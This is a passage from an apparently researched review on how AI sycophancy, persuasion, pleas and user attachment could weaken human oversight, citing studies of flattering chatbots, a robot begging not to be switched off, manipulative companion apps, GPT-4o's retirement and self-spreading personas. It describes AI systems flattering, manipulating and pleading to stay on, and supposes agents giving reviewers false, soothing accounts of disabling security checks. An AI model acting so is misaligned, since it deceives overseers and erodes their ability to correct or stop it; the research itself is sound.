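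This experiment bears mainly on judging, one of the overseer's four abilities. Suppose the invented reviewer approves a change without running all the tests and later mentions this to the agent, which replies that the decision was sensible given the deadline. The reviewer ought to reopen the approval, which is a little like apologising because it means admitting a mistake. The agent's reply could make the reviewer surer of the decision and less willing to reopen it. However, Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own conduct, whereas overseers mostly judge the system's. The increase in trust is the result closest to judging the system, and it is smaller.

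Participants in the study rated the flattering and critical systems as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realise that it makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. Users may miss the flattery in a given reply partly because the replies seldom told people they were "right" and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language, which is also how agents usually explain code changes.

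Two obvious remedies, a plainer tone and disclosure that a reply came from an AI system, made no significant difference to people's verdicts. Cheng and colleagues tested them in separate experiments with imagined quarrels. In one, half the replies were warm and chatty and half were plain. In the other, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI system. Unlike Kirk and colleagues, they varied warmth and agreement separately, and only agreement changed people's judgment of the quarrel. A company that made its agent sound drier might therefore reduce attachment to it without making reviewers more critical of their own decisions.

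### What would people have heard otherwise?

Ben Tappin, a researcher at the London School of Economics, thinks the study doesn't show that flattering chatbots do harm. He argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether they do harm depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Many would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might have flattered them just as much. The study instead compared chatbots with strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, who have no friendship to protect.

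Tappin also objects to the other chatbot in the live experiment, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point difference is therefore between a flattering chatbot and a harshly critical one. The researchers asked for ratings only after the conversation, and every group had a conversation, so we can't tell how much the flattery raised people's certainty and how much the criticism lowered it. If the two effects were equal, flattery alone would account for about half a point. He accepts that the study is well designed to compare more and less sycophantic AI, but disputes the wider conclusion about harm.

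Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study's methods in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to Science. In their response to Meng, the researchers wrote that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider, and that any single baseline is imperfect because users often expect several roles at once. This concedes part of Tappin's point about the human comparison but doesn't settle his point about the critical chatbot.

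The right comparison is easier to identify for oversight, because a reviewer who doesn't ask the agent will usually ask a colleague or nobody. If the colleague would also have approved the change, the agent's flattery has done no harm. Human colleagues can be poor critics too, as Smith's supervisors at the FBI were when they accepted his assurances about Leung for years. But a colleague who asks to see the test results is very valuable, and a reviewer who feels reassured may never consult one.

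The study offers some support for giving reviewers a critical AI system to argue with, since the critical version left people less sure of themselves than the flattering one did. But people also trusted the critical version less and were less keen to use it again, so a reviewer who could choose between the two might soon stop consulting it.

### A robot that asked to stay on

A plea affects a later stage of oversight than flattery does, when the overseer may already have decided to stop the system. The chatbot LaMDA produced text about a deep fear of being turned off, but Lemoine had no means of turning it off at the time. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave people the means to switch off a robot in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …*.

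Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week of activities with it and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's scripted lines. At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker said that saving the data would take some time and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot then begged them not to, saying it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not.

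The wording matters because the experimenters had made the switch optional. Participants could leave the robot on without breaking an instruction or losing anything, and three of the 14 who did so gave having a free choice as a reason. Others may have understood the sentence differently. Asked afterwards whether it had sounded like a request or a free choice, participants gave answers that averaged about halfway between the two.

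In an earlier experiment, published in 2007, Bartneck and colleagues asked participants to switch off a robot. People hesitated three times as long if the robot had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions during a game. The study did not compare robots that objected with robots that stayed silent. Horstmann and colleagues describe two other experiments in which people received firm orders to mistreat a robot, and all of them obeyed. In one, they gave it electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts, although they showed compassion for it. In the other, they smashed a much simpler robot with a hammer.

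The robots and tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but a plea seems likely to have more influence on someone who has no clear instruction. A tester has such an instruction if the protocol requires ending a run whenever the model tries to copy itself. An executive deciding whether to retire a model has far more discretion, though probably less contact with it.

The experiment tested whether people would switch a robot off, and it didn't find that fondness stopped them. For half the participants, the robot joked and told stories about itself, and for the rest it was businesslike. People liked the joking robot more, and this liking went with more stress after the decision, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. Participants who switched the robot off hesitated longest after a plea from the businesslike robot, about 14 seconds on average, compared with 6 after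 a plea from the joking one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had already formed. A plea from a coding agent that had discussed only code for six months might have a similar effect.

Eight of the people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Pity for a stranger could explain both reasons, and emotional dependency could hardly have formed in ten minutes. The experiment had about 20 people in each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of liking the robot.

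The plea delayed participants who were enthusiastic about technology but had no clear effect on the others, although the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Most overseers are presumably enthusiastic about technology too, so they may not be immune to such pleas.

The robot could only repeat a scripted line, whereas a current language model could adapt its plea to the person and answer objections. On the other hand, most AI systems at work have no face or body to pity. People who had used one system for a month, like Kirk and colleagues' participants, would be good subjects for a new test. If researchers let them save the system from closing, at some cost in pay, and had only half the systems plead, they could compare the effect of the plea with the effect of attachment. (The withdrawal of GPT-4o later gave some evidence about attached users, though without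 a control group.)

### Can AI out-argue people?

An overseer who asks an agent why it switched off a security check will usually get an argument in reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive an AI's arguments can be. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

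The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which positions everyone would argue for.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people chosen at random | None | 4.7 |
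| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Written instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

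The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the information was wrong.

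An agent can put more claims into its explanation than a reviewer has time to check, and the explanation may persuade the reviewer even if some of the claims are false. A limit on length would help, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. Reviewers have a great advantage over the participants because they can look at the code and the logs. Expertise may help only modestly, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more.

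The fourth experiment measured what people did after being persuaded. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence. The sum was small and giving to charity is pleasant, so the result is weak evidence about whether an overseer could be persuaded to neglect a duty.

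When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. This fading would protect an overseer who had months to reflect, but not one who approves a change half an hour after reading the agent's explanation.

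### Does it help to know that the persuader is an AI?

Overseers, unlike Hackenburg's participants, know that they are dealing with an AI system. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which believing this made people easier to persuade. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening with a language model that always argued against their view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. Many people assumed that an AI's position was fixed or that it held no real opinion, so they saw little point in arguing.

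Cheng and colleagues found no such difference when they varied the supposed source of a reply, but their participants only read the reply and could not argue with it, so the two results are compatible. Experienced overseers may also behave differently from Tomaino's participants, since they know how readily many models back down under pressure. A tester whose job is to challenge the model has much more reason to argue than a supervisor with forty permission requests to get through.

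A third party could exploit this by giving an AI system false arguments to make. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model was told either to promote the theory or to debunk it, and was allowed to lie. Both versions changed average belief substantially. People who talked to the promoting version found it more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who talked to the debunking version. Someone's trust in a system is therefore a poor guide to whether it has misled them.

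A simple instruction to give only accurate information made the promotion much less effective, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs. This is the only result here with much bearing on consulting others, because a colleague could give an overseer such a correction. But Costello and colleagues delivered the corrections themselves, whereas an isolated overseer would first have to realise that something was wrong and then find somebody to ask.

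### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these effects come from short encounters, but the usual fear is that overseers will be influenced slowly and never notice. The comparison with coercive control suggested that hundreds of harmless-looking messages might together achieve what no single message could. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a version of this idea in a field experiment with 3,160 people.

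The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

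Two months of covert persuasion had less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. This counts against the assumption that influence is strong because it is slow and hidden. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on the number of claims made, which would explain the result. A chatbot that must wait for its topic to come up, and then hide its intent, can make far fewer claims than one that argues openly for 15 minutes. Some of the gap might close with time, since the effect of an open conversation fades.

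Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that the results from studies do not carry over to the real world. Tadepalli points out that any political campaign or intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working outside the laboratory. Tappin, who also worked on the Hackenburg study, suggests this is because most people are busy and hard to interest in politics.

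That reason is less reassuring for overseers than for voters. Busy voters can ignore a chatbot's case for a policy, but a company pays a reviewer to read the agent's case for its own work. If the agent has done something odd, the reviewer has to ask it why, and an openly persuasive conversation may follow. There would also be more opportunities for covert persuasion than in the experiment, because the quality of the agent's work comes up every day, while an economic policy might come up in conversation once a fortnight. The agent would seldom need to argue against the reviewer's existing view, because most reviewers who have worked with an agent for months already think it is fairly good.

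The eight-week experiment also did not test emotional dependency. It measured opinions about an economic policy, which people can change without caring about the chatbot. Dependency can also affect only what people report, without changing their opinions. To detect that, researchers would have to tell some users that reporting a fault would lead to the system's withdrawal, tell others that it would lead only to a repair, and compare how many in each group reported the fault.

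## Observation: what happens between deployed chatbots and attached users

When companies retire a popular model, they take away a chatbot that some users have spent a year growing attached to, which no researcher could ethically do. Many people also talk to chatbots for far longer than any trial has lasted. Companies keep records of the conversations, and some users describe them in interviews or on public forums. These records and accounts show what attached users say and do when nobody is paying them and, in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o, how a company responded when those users protested. They can't isolate causes as a randomised trial can.

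### A week of conversations with Claude

Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They examined how often a conversation might undermine someone's control over their own life by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

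Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user may come to believe something false about the relationship. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection first, it may displace the user's own values. If Claude drafts an angry message and the user sends it, the user may have done something they would not have done alone. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person really valued or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

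The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations that had little to do with the harms being studied, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm, and for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. Software grouped similar conversations, and a model summarised each group. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read these summaries instead of the conversations.

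| What the model rated | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Potential for value judgments that aren't the user's own | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Potential for actions against the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |
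| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 1 in 55 |
| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the AI | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to its wisdom completely | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 8,500 |

The severe rates are low, but they depend heavily on where the line between moderate and severe falls, because moderate potential for harmful actions was about 50 times as common as severe potential. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other. But moderate and severe are only one level apart on the four-level scale, so a figure like 1 in 6,000 is a rough guide.

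The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, often with consequences such as a broken relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. These rates are probably underestimates, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

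Users led most of these conversations. They asked what to do, what to say and whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom objected to the answers. Most conversations about beliefs escalated, with each confirmation followed by a bolder claim, as the *folie à deux* account predicts. Conversations about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level.

All four amplifying factors correlated with greater potential for harm. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links to signs of actual harm, which is consistent with the idea that attached people act on what a chatbot tells them. But the same model rated the factors and the harm from the same text, so an emotional transcript could have raised both scores. A crisis such as a divorce may also make people quicker to grow attached and quicker to send a message they regret.

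Some of the summaries describe emotional dependency almost exactly as this reference defines it. In one group with severe attachment, users treated the AI as a spouse or partner and, to avoid losing it, kept "memory files" to carry its identity from one conversation to the next. In over half of these cases, the user said the relationship was real and not role-play, which leaves many cases where it is unclear whether the user was role-playing.

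Isolation is harder to assess. Most users with moderate or severe reliance had some human support but felt it had gaps, and about a quarter had no working support. Some avoided other people even when Claude suggested turning to them. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether these users had lost touch with people before or after they began to rely on Claude. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which mostly check one exchange at a time.

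Software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations and showed almost no potential for harm. This is the most reassuring finding for overseers, but the method made such a result likely because the first step removed purely technical conversations. If an agent gave a reviewer a false but soothing explanation of why it had switched off a security check, the first step would probably have removed that conversation.

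### What users liked

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Ratings therefore show only the harm that users recognise, and a reviewer who has come to overrate an agent would presumably give it a thumbs up too.

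Developers who train on such ratings may teach a model to do more of what users like in the moment. The researchers tested a later step, the "preference model" that developers often use to score answers during training in place of human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations meant to invite harmful answers, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get them. They drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used Anthropic's preference model to select among them. The selected answers were harmful about as often as a random selection would have been. In this test, the training signal did not penalise the behaviour but did not clearly reward it either, which is a milder problem than the users' ratings alone would suggest.

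The rated conversations also became more worrying over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise appeared even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the release to be the whole cause. Newer models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, leaving users with less reason to rate conversations about mistakes, so that emotional conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic says each generation of its models has been less sycophantic than the last, which makes it less likely that flattery alone drove the trend.

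### Rates per conversation and rates per user

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so that share would be about 1.2 million people.

ChatGPT's figure counts users, while Claude's rate of 1 in 1,200, or 0.08 per cent, counts conversations, so the difference doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users are nearly twice as attached. Suppose Claude's users average 12 conversations a week. If severe attachment appeared at random in 1 conversation out of 1,200, about 1 user in 100 would show it in a given week. But attachment belongs to particular people, who probably talk more than others. If each of them had 60 conversations a week and showed it in every one, just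 1 attached user in 6,000 would produce the same rate.

OpenAI reported signs of attachment among 0.15 per cent of weekly users but in only 0.03 per cent of messages. The two companies also set different thresholds, since "potentially heightened" attachment is a much weaker condition than not knowing who you are without the AI. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the results a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms.

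We can't infer from either rate how common attachment is among overseers. Ordinary users choose when to talk to a chatbot and what to tell it, while a reviewer has to spend the day with an agent and mostly discusses code. An attached reviewer might also never type anything affectionate, knowing the employer can read the logs.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps replied when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

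On average, 37 per cent of replies from five of the apps were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. These replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints about something the user would miss, and descriptions of the character grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so this behaviour is avoidable.

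We can't tell from the study whether companies intended this. Most of the apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so longer conversations earn them money. But on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character could be written as possessive even if the company had never thought about goodbyes.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. Those who read that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Those who got a needier reply, in which the chatbot claimed to exist solely for the user, stayed for 42 seconds.

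People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening. In another experiment, the needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app. The hint about one more thing, which was the most effective tactic, did not, although people recognised it as somewhat manipulative.

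An extra 80 seconds hardly amounts to isolation, and the experiments did not measure attachment. Lengthening the earlier conversation from 5 to 15 minutes made no difference, so the effect does not seem to require a relationship. A coding agent could hold a reviewer's attention in the same way by ending every answer with an offer of one more improvement. This would matter mainly if it happened dozens of times a day and took time the reviewer would have spent with colleagues.

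### Sixteen young adults in love with an AI companion

The goodbye experiments involved strangers, whereas *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Most used companion apps, but a few had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or another general-purpose system.

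Several companions produced replies that would look controlling in a human partner. One participant told her companion about her boyfriend and got a reply questioning why she had another man. She then began calling him her "boy best friend". When she visited his city, she received messages questioning why she was with a person and not with the companion. Another woman tried to leave a companion whose messages had included criticism of her dress and an instruction to change it. She received a reply with pleas to stay and a threat of suicide. It frightened her, although she knew no real person was involved, and she became afraid to try such a relationship again.

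Other replies encouraged contact with people. A student told her AI companion that she would like to go out and talk to others. It agreed that this might be good for her, but added that until she did, "you always have me". That offered her an alternative to going out, although an auditor who sorted messages as for or against human company would probably count the reply as for. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to point such users towards other people. In one of its published examples, ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people give, not replace them. The example doesn't show whether users then go and see anyone.

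In the case closest to an overseer's work, a 23-year-old who used Claude and Gemini had been discussing a topic with an AI system, which wrote an essay about it and thanked "my human partner" at the end. She asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. A similar acknowledgement could appear at the end of any shared project, including a software release, and most reviewers would presumably laugh and delete it.

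Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to keep their users. That may be right, since one participant described how quarrels used up her free messages until she had to pay for more. But Chen and Hiniker, like Biderman, had to infer intention from effects, because interviews and chat excerpts show only what a system produced. The companion that threatened suicide, for example, was a character that another user, not the company, had based on a mentally ill figure from a book.

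The participants had answered notices on Reddit, Discord and RedNote or had written publicly about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share. People who felt ashamed, or who had tried a companion and found it dull, probably stayed away. The study shows that such replies occur but can't show how often.

It also shows that people leave, as six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which also draws on 16 participants, one young man stopped needing his companion once his exams were over. Another didn't bother to tell his companion about a row with his mother, because it kept losing track of earlier conversations and he would have had to explain everything again. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adding memory did little to increase attachment, but this second man's experience suggests that losing memory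 may still weaken an existing attachment. A reviewer whose agent remembers six months of shared work would not have this reason to drift away.

### How users delayed the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

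OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the people overseeing it. Expert testers spend a lot of time with each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The formal test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

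The testers noticed a problem, though they couldn't quite name it, and the people with the authority to act gave more weight to users who had enjoyed the result. Nothing in this account suggests that the testers had become attached to the model. OpenAI also suspected that user ratings had done harm earlier, during training. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which may have weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The sycophancy was a by-product of training changes that had each looked beneficial by itself.

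On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other earlier models from ChatGPT. It reversed course within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for GPT-4o back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" in a Reddit post quoted by Fortune (2026).

This was close to the test for emotional dependency, which is whether someone minds an equally capable replacement. Many people did, including Linn Vailt, a Swedish software developer. The Guardian's *AI lovers grieve loss of ChatGPT's old model* (2025) describes her as well aware that her ChatGPT companion was not a living creature, but she still found the change horrible and compared it to someone moving all the furniture in her house. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang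 and Razi, 2026) found the same pattern in 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers, where knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so their collection can't show how many users feel this way, but it gives little reason to hope that technical knowledge will protect overseers.

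The replacement differed from GPT-4o, however. OpenAI said that some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A novelist who finds that GPT-5 writes worse dialogue, for example, has a practical complaint, and any measure of the protest will mix such complaints with grief.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. In the month after the GPT-5 update, the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20 to 33 per cent, and expressions of sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts about it rose more, from 13 to 38 per cent, as one would expect of an app built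 for intimacy.

The other study looked at posts protesting GPT-4o's removal and found that only about 13 to 17 per cent used the language of grief or attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Users who felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to grieve. The sample was small, but if it is typical, most of the complaints OpenAI received did not express attachment, and many of the rest came from customers objecting to losing something they had paid for.

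The protests also influenced later models. OpenAI (2026) says that the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In November 2025, a few weeks after publishing its estimate of attachment, the company made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) described this change as potentially dangerous for isolated or vulnerable users.

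On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It did so on 13 February (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), but software developers could still use the model, and some users had already begun building their own copies that way. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that how people make sense of losing a companion depends partly on how final the loss seems, and this loss was not quite final. Other users were angry and grieving. The day after the retirement, The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) called these users a powerful consumer bloc and said one of their forums, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, had 48,000 members.

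Attached users and other dissatisfied customers together delayed the retirement by about six months. The executives who made these decisions need not have felt any attachment to GPT-4o themselves. The hypothetical reviewer's case leaves out this way for attachment to affect oversight, in which attached customers can put pressure on a detached person who has the power to stop a system.

The episode doesn't show that such pressure would prevail if a model were dangerous. OpenAI did not present the August withdrawal as a safety measure, so it lost little by giving way. In April, when it saw a safety problem in an update, it reversed the update within days, despite users' apparent approval. But users had known the April version for only a weekend, whereas by August they had known GPT-4o for more than a year. A company that found a serious fault in a model that had been in use that long would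 have to act quickly against the wishes of users who had grown used to it.

### Personas that users spread

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes users who went beyond defending an AI system and publicised its persona. Lopez searched a large number of Reddit accounts and found a recurring pattern, mostly involving GPT-4o and mostly from the spring of 2025 onwards. In long conversations, often about spirituality or consciousness, the chatbot took on a persona with a name and a mission. The user came to see themselves and the persona as a pair, or "dyad". They then posted the persona's writings, argued for AI rights, and shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

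Lopez called most of these relationships parasitic because they seemed to serve the persona's spread at the user's expense. But she did not think most of the users were psychotic, and she judged some cases harmless or even good for the person. Mental illness, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and an interest in mysticism seemed common among the users, but without a comparison group she could not tell whether they were more common than among other people who post about such subjects.

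Raymond Douglas, who also worked on the Claude study, examined the comparison to parasites in a later essay, *Persona Parasitology*. He argued that if this is parasitism, the biology of parasites should yield testable predictions about it. He also thought it was easy to mistake the persona for the parasite, when the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied from one chat to another and the persona is closer to a symptom. A persona can therefore be sincerely kind while the text that produces it spreads aggressively and does harm.

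This distinction is useful for oversight because overseers don't have to decide whether a persona is plotting anything. Suppose a tester copies a prompt from a colleague because it makes the model very candid, and then passes it on. A prompt that testers want to share will reach more of them, even if nobody is deceived and the model has no plan. If the prompt also makes the model more agreeable, a whole team could end up with the same inflated opinion of the model, and each member would take the others' agreement as independent support. This is only a possibility, since Lopez's cases came from the general public.

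Public posts are a poor place to look for overseers. Lopez could find only people whose personas had led them to post, so her method would have exaggerated how often personas spread and missed anyone who talked to a similar persona every night and told nobody. A tester under a confidentiality agreement would have to keep quiet, whatever they felt. The tester would also be unlikely to answer a researcher's notice on Reddit, and conversations with an unreleased model would not appear in a sample of consumer traffic. The employer holds the only logs that could reveal such an attachment.

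## Workplace studies: how AI affects whom overseers consult and what they see

An overseer can become isolated from colleagues without becoming attached to an AI system. The overseer may ask the AI instead of getting a second opinion from a colleague, and an executive who reads an AI summary of a meeting doesn't hear which colleague sounded worried. In both cases the overseer is using the tools as the employer intended, so this isolation could affect many overseers.

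### Surveys of workers who turn to AI for support

Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury surveyed 1,545 American knowledge workers who regularly used AI. *'AI is my best friend in my work'* (Dobson, 2026) reports that 74 per cent used it for at least one kind of personal or social support. Sixty-four per cent used it for career advice, 50 per cent for friendship and enjoyment, and 35 per cent for emotional support and coping with stress. These figures do not measure emotional dependency, since someone who wants career advice would presumably take it from any equally good tool.

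Of the workers surveyed, 52 per cent felt moderately or highly lonely at work, and only 12 per cent said AI made them less lonely. The survey covered only AI users, so it can't show whether non-users are less lonely. Hadley told Dobson that the data did not indicate that talking with AI makes people lonelier in general. But Hadley also described no longer asking colleagues, outside experts or research assistants questions that AI could now answer. If someone who studies the problem has drifted into this habit, a busy reviewer could easily do the same.

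Companies' own surveys produce more dramatic numbers. *Most workers want an AI chatbot to be their work best friends* (Stoller, 2025) describes a study by the advisory firm KPMG in which 99 per cent of workers were interested in a chatbot that could become a close friend or trusted companion at work. Because almost everyone gave the same answer, researchers can't use this question to identify who is at risk.

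MOO's *The AI loneliness epidemic (and how we're tackling it)* reports that 84 per cent of employees whose companies encouraged them to use AI felt lonely at work. MOO, a printing company, surveyed 1,000 American knowledge workers. According to HR Dive, the figure for everyone in the survey was nearly 79 per cent, only about five points lower. A 2024 Gallup poll, cited by HR Brew, found that one in five workers worldwide felt lonely. Since estimates of loneliness differ so much between surveys, the five-point gap is weak evidence about AI's effect.

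### Asking colleagues for less help

In studies published in 2023, Tang and colleagues linked frequent work with AI to loneliness, insomnia and more drinking. They also found that people who worked with AI felt a greater need for company and helped their colleagues more. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as signs that AI could either weaken relationships at work or lead people to seek them out.

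Giving help is less useful for oversight than asking for it. A lonely reviewer who helps a colleague with a spreadsheet gets some company, but the colleague doesn't see the agent's log. Later studies of asking for help had less encouraging results. Chow and colleagues describe a survey of service workers in China in which those who collaborated more with AI sought less help, because they felt they already had what they needed. In another study, people who got help from AI instead of colleagues felt more independent and less indebted, which led them to ask AI more often.

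Chow and colleagues then ran an experiment with 248 American knowledge workers who used AI at least a few times a week. Each person read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due that day, eight in which they used AI and two in which they did not. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

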